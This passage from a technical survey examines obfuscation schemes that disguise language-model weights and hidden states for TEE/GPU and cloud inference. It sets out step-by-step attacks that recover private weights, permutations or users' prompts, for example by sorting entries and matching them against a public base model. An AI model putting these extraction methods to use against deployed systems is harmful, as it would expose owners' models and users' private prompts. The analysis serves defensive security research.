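Suppose a private column is (3, 5, 2). The first mask changes only the first entry, and the GPU receives (10, 5, 2). An attacker who knows the mask's direction learns the last two entries but not the first. The TEE then switches to a mask that changes only the second entry and sends (3, −4, 2), so the attacker now knows the whole column. Scaling doesn't prevent this, because neither mask changes the third entry. If the TEE also doubles the second version to (6, −8, 4), the attacker can see that the third entry went from 2 to 4 and halve the second version to undo the scaling.

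The directions of a real mask involve all the entries, but the result is the same. In a single view, the mask hides the part of the weights that lies along its own directions, but a second mask with different directions leaves that part exposed. Changing only the permutation or the scaling doesn't expose it, because every view then shows the same column directions.

Keeping the key fixed isn't safe either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one view of ArrowCloak's weights. However, changing the key undermines the main advantage of the higher-rank masks tested in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, which is that they hide part of every column even from an attacker who knows the order. An attacker with views under several keys could use ArrowRevelio to recover the column order in each, then use the other views to fill in the directions each one is missing. Nobody appears to have tested this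 combination.

Changing the sparse mask also exposes weights, because an entry hidden in one view is usually visible in the next. But it complicates the rank test, since the masked entries no longer cancel when the attacker compares two views. Zhou and colleagues propose repeating the test on random subsets of rows. Subsets without masked entries give the expected rank, while the others usually give a higher one. The attacker can use the lowest rank that occurs repeatedly, and locate the masked entries from the subsets whose rank is higher.

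They describe this strategy but report no experiment with it. It should get harder as the mask becomes denser, because the attacker needs a block of at least about 25,000 unmasked entries to compare two random sets of 80 columns. If a mask changes 0.002% of the entries at random, about 60% of blocks that size are unmasked. If it changes 1%, practically none are, and the attacker would need another way to find the first matching columns, perhaps by using the public model.

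### Mixing rows and columns

Collapse works because each disguised column still comes from a single private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose combining private columns in pairs. They choose the pairs at random, and for each pair they pick secret numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and replace the columns $w_1$ and $w_2$ by

$$w_1 + \beta w_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha w_1 + (1 + \alpha\beta)\,w_2.$$

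With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the GPU receives $w_1 + 2w_2$ and $w_1 + 3w_2$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $w_2$, and subtracting twice the second from three times the first gives $w_1$. The TEE does the same with the GPU's results, so it needs only a few operations per value. GroupCover also mixes columns, but according to Zhou and colleagues, it groups them by the distances between them, which the public model may help an attacker guess.

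The proposal also mixes rows. If $M_X$ and $M_W$ are two secret mixing matrices, the GPU receives the input $XM_X$ and the weights

$$M_X^{-1}(W + S + L)\,M_W.$$

The matrix $M_X$ cancels in the product, and the TEE then undoes $M_W$ and subtracts the effect of the masks. Zhou and colleagues show that combinations of the old and new steps can again be reduced to this form.

They timed a prototype on one attention block and one feed-forward block of BERT-Base. The new scheme took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak and 856 for the four older disguises combined. The GPU's multiplications took less than 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest was spent moving data and adding and removing the disguise. The comparison doesn't include running the same blocks entirely inside the TEE, so it doesn't show how much time the GPU saves.

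Against the new scheme, Collapse averaged 62.2% accuracy, about the same as a black-box attacker. Across nine combinations of model and task, its accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the black-box accuracy. The highest ratio was for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the sentiment task SST-2, where Collapse reached 66.9% and the black-box attacker reached 51.2%. An attacker who always used the better of the two methods would average about 1.06 times the black-box accuracy.

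Zhou and colleagues say they did not adapt Collapse to the new scheme, and they claim no formal security guarantee for the scheme. They leave attacks on the mixing matrices to future work. One possible attack would compare estimates of the first layer's input $X$ with the $XM_X$ that the GPU receives. The attacker knows what text the device is processing, and can estimate $X$ by running the public model on the same text. Each column of $M_X$ has only two nonzero entries, so enough of these comparisons might reveal $M_X$. A one-time pad on the inputs would prevent this.

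Once the attacker has undone the row mixing and removed the low-rank mask, each remaining column is close to a combination of two public columns. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs of columns, so the attacker can try them all.

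## Why these schemes lack a security definition

Designers have often called a scheme secure without stating exactly what an attacker should be unable to do. Without such a statement, nobody can prove the scheme secure, and people can disagree about whether an attack has broken it.

### What a definition has to fix

A security definition has to answer five questions:

- What does the attacker see? A complete file, the weights on a GPU and a trace of memory traffic all reveal different things.
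- What does the attacker already know? ArrowMatch recovers almost everything with the public base model and can't start without it.
- How much can the attacker collect, and can they choose the inputs? Collapse needs four views of the same weights, while the attack on reused noise needs the freedom to send the TEE unusual values.
- What counts as success? It could be exact weights, a good surrogate, the architecture or proof of origin.
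- What may leak anyway? The model's answers always do, and a designer may decide to give away more.

In *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a provider and a user run a language model together. The user is not supposed to learn the provider's weights, and the provider is not supposed to learn the user's prompt. To save time, the system makes the scaling weights of the normalisation layers public. These are less than 0.01% of the parameters, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how public parameters affect the difficulty of stealing the rest.

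For surrogate models, a definition could compare the attacker with someone who has only black-box access. For every attacker $A$ within stated limits on time, data and views, there would have to be a black-box attacker $B$ with similar resources such that

$$\Pr[A \text{ succeeds}] \le \Pr[B \text{ succeeds}] + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very small. The probabilities would cover the random choice of the key and of the private model. None of the lightweight disguises described so far comes with a valid proof of this kind.

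If a designer reorders a hidden layer uniformly at random, the disguised file provably reveals nothing that a copy with the neurons in sorted order doesn't, however much computing power the attacker has. Anyone with the sorted copy can shuffle its neurons and get a file with exactly the same probability distribution as the disguised one. Cryptographers call a procedure that imitates the attacker's view in this way a simulator.

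This proof is correct, but it gives an owner very little protection because it shows only that the original order stays secret, and the sorted file is already a working copy of the model. A useless scheme can be provably secure if the security definition allows the wrong things to leak.

Scaling doesn't even have this guarantee, because there is no way to choose uniformly among all positive numbers. The designer has to pick a range. If the factors lie between 0.6 and 1.4 and a disguised neuron has length 7, its original length was between 5 and 11.7.

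### Counting keys

Many papers give the number of possible keys instead of a security definition. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) describes STIP, in which a company has a cloud provider run its language model. The cloud receives weights with permuted rows and columns, and users permute their data to match. Yuan and colleagues put the chance of guessing a permutation of $d$ entries at $1/d!$ and call the chance of a successful attack negligible. PermLLM's security analysis relies on a similar count, with $32! > 2^{117}$ possible orders for 32 attention heads and $4096! > 2^{43250}$ for a hidden state.

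The number of possible keys measures only how long it would take to try them all. A newspaper cryptogram that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 88 bits, but people solve it by hand because they can work out one letter at a time. Permuted weights can also be recovered one column at a time. A permutation of 768 columns has about 6,260 bits of key, but comparing every disguised column with every public one takes only $768^2 = 589{,}824$ comparisons. With 4,096 columns, the key grows to 43,250 bits and the number of comparisons to 16.8 million, which a laptop can still do easily.

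STIP is harder to attack than this, because it permutes both sides of each matrix. If $W$ is a query matrix, the cloud sees

$$W' = \pi^\top W \pi_1,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_1$ are permutations. An attacker can't compare columns entry by entry, since their entries are out of order too. But sorting the entries within each column removes the row permutation. Thomas and colleagues used this idea in a 2025 paper, *Hidden No More*. As *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) summarises it, their attack eliminates one permutation by sorting and recovers the other by matching neighbours.

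Suppose a public matrix has the columns (1, 4, 7) and (5, 2, 3), and the disguised one has (3, 5, 2) and (7, 1, 4). Sorting the entries within each disguised column gives (2, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 7), so they correspond to the second and first public columns. Restoring the column order gives the disguised rows (7, 3), (1, 5) and (4, 2). Matching these to the public rows (1, 5), (4, 2) and (7, 3) gives the row permutation.

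Sorting discards information, so real columns will look more alike once sorted, and fine-tuning could cause some wrong matches. However, STIP uses the same $\pi$ in every layer. In a 32-layer model, at least 128 matrices have their rows ordered by $\pi$, and an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them.

Yuan and colleagues consider an attacker who knows some of the original data. They acknowledge that anyone who has both $x$ and $x\pi$ can recover $\pi$ by matching columns, and they recommend changing the permutations that users share. They dismiss the same problem for the weights, arguing that an attacker who already has the weights has no reason to attack. This overlooks attackers who have approximately the right weights, such as those of the openly available models that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned to develop their own two services.

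The paper also considers a cloud operator who signs up as a user and so learns $\pi$. It argues that the weights remain safe because only the developer knows the second permutation, $\pi_1$. But undoing $\pi$ leaves $W\pi_1$, the form that TransLinkGuard uses and ArrowMatch breaks. A cloud operator with a user account and the public base model could probably recover most of the private weights.

Some designers permute the vocabulary instead, so that the server doesn't know which token each row of the embedding matrix represents. For a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, roughly the size used in PermLLM's tests, the key is about 2 million bits long. Even so, *DeepInvert* (2026) describes the protection as limited, because an attacker can often identify the rows by matching them to public embeddings.

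An attacker who can choose the input may be able to make most of the keys equivalent. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) demonstrates this on a defence from Thomas and colleagues, which shuffles a prompt's token vectors. The attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token, so all the vectors in a block are identical except the start marker's. A block of 16 vectors has $16!$ orders, about 21 trillion, but because swapping identical vectors changes nothing, the attacker sees only 16 different results, one for each position of the start marker.

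*When Shuffling Fails* mainly attacks KV-Cloak, which disguises the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens. A probe of 2,048 tokens was enough to calibrate the attack in every configuration tested. In a test with 3,000 prompts and 13 model configurations, the attack then recovered all 116,571,072 tokens, measured by which tokens occurred and how often, ignoring order. Also scaling the vectors did not stop it. The attacker has to calibrate separately for each secret configuration, so a security definition for such a scheme must specify whether the attacker can submit prompts.

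STIP's analysis adds a statistical argument based on distance correlation, which measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other and is 0 when they are independent. Yuan and colleagues cite a theorem that bounds the average correlation between a hidden state and its permuted version after a random linear layer. On the weights of a GPT-2 model, the measured correlation was 0.062 with STIP and 0.76 with random projections.

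A low correlation doesn't stop an attacker who knows what to compute. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3) differ in every position, but sorting makes them identical. The theorem also averages over random linear layers, whereas an attacker who has the public base model knows approximately which layer the model uses.

### Surviving chosen attacks

*CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relies more on experiments. Its system involves a model developer, a cloud provider and a user. For linear layers, it splits the user's data between the developer and the cloud so that neither can read it alone. For nonlinear steps, the cloud receives the complete hidden states, permuted in a secret order, and computes on them directly. This is much faster, but it makes the prompt's secrecy depend on the permutation.

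To test this, Luo and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts with three published attacks. SIP trains a network to turn hidden states back into text. EIA searches for tokens that would produce the observed states, and BRE does the same with embeddings. The table shows average ROUGE-L scores for GPT-2 Large on text from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original text appears in the reconstruction in the right order, and 100 is a perfect match.

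| Attack | Original hidden states | Permuted hidden states | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | 87.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| EIA | 91.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| BRE | 75.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Permutation reduced the three attacks almost to the level of random input, but all three treat the permuted states as if they were in the original order. Moving 20% of the entries was enough to make reconstruction much worse. These tests therefore show that the attacks depend on order, but leave open whether an attacker could use something else.

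Luo and colleagues also tried and failed to recover the permutation itself by looking for patterns and by searching. They argue that this should be difficult because there are at least 768! possible keys, and because a token's hidden state changes with its context, so an attacker can't make a fixed table of tokens and states. They write that no existing work had compromised permuted hidden states of transformers.

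Thomas and colleagues' attack gets around both obstacles. It requires knowledge of the model, which Luo and colleagues had granted their own attacker too. In models such as GPT-2, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore recover a prompt from left to right:

1. Take the tokens recovered so far and add each token in the vocabulary in turn.
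2. Run the model to get the hidden state that each candidate would produce.
3. Sort the entries of these states and of the observed state.
4. Keep the candidate whose sorted state is closest to the observed one, and go on to the next position.

If the observed state is (0.2, −1.3, 0.7) and the candidates "cat" and "dog" would give (0.7, 0.2, −1.3) and (0.5, −0.9, 0.6), only "cat" has the same sorted entries, so the attacker can identify the token without finding the permutation. The changing context isn't an obstacle because the attacker already knows it by this point. The attacker checks at most 5 million candidates for a prompt of 100 tokens with 50,000 possibilities each. BERT would require a different search because its hidden states also depend on later tokens.

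In the protocol as Luo and colleagues describe it, the cloud may not need this attack. It holds the embedding matrix with its columns permuted by $\pi$ but its rows still in vocabulary order, and it receives the prompt's embeddings, permuted by the same $\pi$, to normalise them. It could apparently identify each token by finding its embedding in the matrix, after allowing for any position vector the model adds. Luo and colleagues' experiments concentrated on the first transformer layer, which comes after this step.

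An attack on prompts doesn't affect every permutation scheme equally. In PermLLM, the user sees the permuted values but already knows the prompt. The concern there is what those values reveal about the provider's weights, which the attack described above doesn't show.

### Resembling a hard problem

ArrowCloak's link to Learning with Errors is a formal resemblance that can be mistaken for a proof. A related argument is that the attacker's equations have too many solutions. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a scheme that mixes the hidden states of different tokens. The attacker sees $U = AH$, where the rows of $H$ are the hidden states and $A$ is a secret matrix. If the hidden states were normally distributed random numbers, infinitely many pairs of $A$ and $H$ would give the same $U$, and the attacker couldn't tell which was right.

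Real hidden states come from text, so most of these solutions are implausible. An attacker with the public model can also test guesses, because the rows of $U$ span the same space as the rows of $H$ as long as $A$ is invertible. If there are fewer tokens than entries in a hidden state, the hidden state of a wrong guess will usually fall outside this space. For example, if $H$ has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every linear combination of them ends in 0, so the attacker can rule out a token with the state (0, 0, 1).

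*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* recognises that hidden states have structure and tests the security of its scheme experimentally. The attack uses a transformer with about 60 million parameters, trained to predict the original hidden states from the mixed ones. It has no position encoding, so it doesn't depend on the order of the rows. If this attack failed, that would be better evidence of security than the failure of an attack designed for unmixed states, but a larger model or a different method might still succeed.

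### The extraction game

Zhou and colleagues come closer to a real definition. They describe model theft as a game, a standard method in cryptography for stating precisely what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. The attacker receives:

- the public base model and a full description of the disguise
- up to $T$ views of the disguised weights, with the inputs and products of every layer on the GPU
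- up to $B$ labelled examples, and the model's normal answers.

The private weights, the keys and everything inside the TEE stay hidden. The attacker can choose later inputs based on earlier results and finally returns a surrogate $\widehat M$. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\widehat M) \ge \mathrm{Acc}(M) - \delta,$$

where $M$ is the private model and $\delta$ is 0.05, the five-point margin used in the experiments with Collapse.

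Defining the game settles most of the five questions above, but it does not establish whether any scheme is secure. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their criterion. A security claim would also have to limit how often an attacker may win, and their definition sets no such limit. It does require every valid disguise to have three properties, one of which is resistance to extraction. The paper's sparse masks, low-rank masks, scalings and permutations seem to fail this requirement, since Collapse succeeds against all of them.

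The fixed margin causes further problems. On MNLI, a private BERT-Base model has roughly 85% accuracy and a black-box attacker roughly 46%. An attacker who reaches 79% loses the game despite closing 85% of the gap between them. On an easier task where the private model scores 95%, a black-box attacker who scores 91% wins without seeing any weights.

Taken literally, the game also allows the attacker to be any efficient program, including one that already contains a good public model for the same task. If that model is accurate enough, the program can win without using the disguised weights, so no disguise would be secure. Cryptographers usually avoid this problem by choosing the secret at random, so that nobody can build the answer into a program beforehand. Comparing the attacker with a black-box attacker also solves it, because the black-box attacker can use the same public model.

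"Efficient" is vague as well. In the game it means polynomial time, which describes how an attack's running time grows as the problem gets larger. BERT-Base always has 768 columns per hidden state, so the term sets no limit for an attack on that model. A definition for a real product would have to set numerical limits on the attacker, such as 1,000 hours on one GPU and 500 labelled examples.

Finally, the game covers only attackers who run the protocol correctly and record what happens. The device's owner can also make the GPU return false values, as in the attack that recovered permutations from reused noise. A scheme could therefore satisfy a strict version of this game and still fail on a customer's computer.

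### A released model loses at once

Zhou and colleagues designed the game for models that keep something inside a TEE. If an owner releases a complete disguised model, the attacker can win by returning it, even with $\delta = 0$, one view and no labelled data.

A definition for released models therefore needs a different goal. The most ambitious is that the file reveals nothing beyond what the network's outputs reveal. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for all programs. It may still be possible for some kinds of network, but permutation and scaling fall far short of it because an attacker can still recover the canonical form from the file.

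A disguise that preserves a model's function exactly can't even hide a copy's origin from an investigator who can run the models. In a game for this goal, the investigator would have the original model and a second file, and would have to decide whether the second is a disguised copy or a separately trained model. The investigator can run both models on a few inputs and compare the output scores. A copy's scores will match the original's to several decimal places every time, which would be extremely unlikely for a separately trained model. To avoid detection by this test, a copier has to change the function at least slightly, for example by fine-tuning, and the definition then has to say how much accuracy the copier may lose.

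### When combining disguises is safe

The paper on Collapse also includes a theorem that two disguises applied one after the other are at least as hard to attack as either disguise alone, provided a certain kind of simulator exists. The simulator must efficiently turn everything an attacker sees under one disguise into what they would see under the combination, with exactly the same probabilities and within the same limits on views and data.

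If a simulator can turn a model protected by a single disguise into one protected by the combination, then anyone who can break the combination can also break the single disguise, by running the simulator and then the attack. For permutation and scaling, this condition is easy to meet when the keys are independent of the weights, because the attacker can apply the missing step without help.

The condition doesn't always hold, and without it a combination of transformations can be weaker than one of them alone. Suppose a designer adds the mask (7, −4) to a private column (1, 2). The result, (8, −2), points about 77 degrees away from the original. If the designer multiplies the column by 100 before adding the same mask, the result is (107, 196), which is only about 2 degrees off, so an attacker who matches directions would have little trouble with it. Nobody can turn (8, −2) into (107, 196)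 without knowing the mask, so there is no simulator and the theorem doesn't apply.

Even when it applies, the theorem only compares disguises with each other, so a combination that is no weaker than its parts can still be weak if the parts are. Zhou and colleagues call the general form of these combinations a "security boundary" and the "most secure" scheme one can build from the four operations. But the form allows every choice of key, including one where the masks are zero and the columns keep their order and length, which leaves $W$ undisguised.

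### Proofs for part of a system

Some systems have a sound proof for one part and rely on a heuristic for another. CENTAUR and PermLLM both use secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking parts. To share the digit 7, the user gives one party a random digit, say 4, and gives the other 3, so that the shares add up to 7 modulo 10. Each share alone is equally likely to be any digit, so it reveals nothing. The two parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

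This guarantee is exact as long as the two parties don't pool their shares. Luo and colleagues prove that what each party sees while computing on shares could have come from a simulator. The proof doesn't cover the nonlinear steps, where the cloud combines the shares and sees the permuted values. An attacker will target those steps, so proving the other steps secure doesn't protect the prompt.

PermLLM weakens secret sharing to make it faster. GPUs work best with floating-point numbers, which don't wrap around, so Zheng and colleagues hide each value by adding noise about 100 times as large. They acknowledge that this doesn't give perfect secrecy and note that the scheme can return to integers. They say PermLLM's main limitation is its non-standard assumption about permutation.

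Designers accept these compromises because full cryptographic protection is so slow. Yuan and colleagues cite CipherGPT, which needs 25 minutes and 90 gigabytes of communication to produce one token with a small GPT-2 model. PermLLM takes about 3 seconds per token for a model with 6 billion parameters on a fast connection, and STIP runs at almost the speed of an unprotected model. Luo and colleagues report that CENTAUR is 5 to 30 times faster than other systems based on secret sharing.

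AloePri, the scheme in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, transforms the weights and adds noise to them, so all the hidden states are noisy too. With permutation alone, sorted entries match exactly, but noise makes every match approximate. More noise should hide more, but it also changes the model's answers.

The AloePri paper also examines attacks that fit its own scheme. It lists the combinations of the scheme's weights that have the two-sided form Thomas and colleagues exploited. It considers two attacks on quantities that the transformation leaves unchanged, one using statistics of the feed-forward weights and the other using blocks of the query and key matrices. Two further attacks try to recover the prompt. One adjusts candidate embeddings until they reproduce the observed states, and the other trains a network to invert those states.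 This list is much better than CENTAUR's three attacks, but resisting every attack on it does not prove that the scheme resists all attacks.

### The case for heuristics

Luo and colleagues defend heuristic protection on the grounds that provable methods are impractical for large models, that users need something in the meantime, and that experiments with attacks are as important as theory. The first two points are reasonable. Nobody would use a cloud service that takes 25 minutes per token, and the realistic alternative is often to send the prompt unprotected. They also argue that permutation suits large models because its protection grows with model size, but this is true only against attacks that guess the key, since matching attacks get only moderately slower as models grow.

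A heuristic disguise can be worth using if it makes an attack more expensive than the thief's other options. Suppose a thief could train an adequate surrogate from the model's answers for \$10,000. A disguise that raises the cost of stealing the weights from \$10 to \$1,000 won't change what the thief does, because stealing them is still cheaper. Raising the cost to \$20,000 would make the surrogate the cheaper option, and raising it further would achieve nothing more against this thief.

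A test of a disguise has to measure the effort needed for an attack adapted to it. The attacker should know exactly how the scheme works, have the public base model and several views, and be able to choose inputs. The designer should then report how much time, data and computing the best attack needed, alongside the same figures for a black-box attacker. The tests of DynaMO, ArrowCloak and the new row and column mixing all used attacks made for earlier schemes, so they don't show how much effort an adapted attack would take.

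Developing an attack can take experts months, and this work may be the largest obstacle a disguise creates. But only the first attacker has to do it. Once somebody publishes the method, others can reuse it with little effort, since an attack such as ArrowRevelio can run in seconds. ShadowNet's disguise lasted about three years before researchers published a way to remove it, and ArrowCloak's lasted about one. That may be long enough for an owner who replaces the model every few months, but not for weights that will stay valuable for years, because an attacker can record the disguised version now and wait for a better attack.
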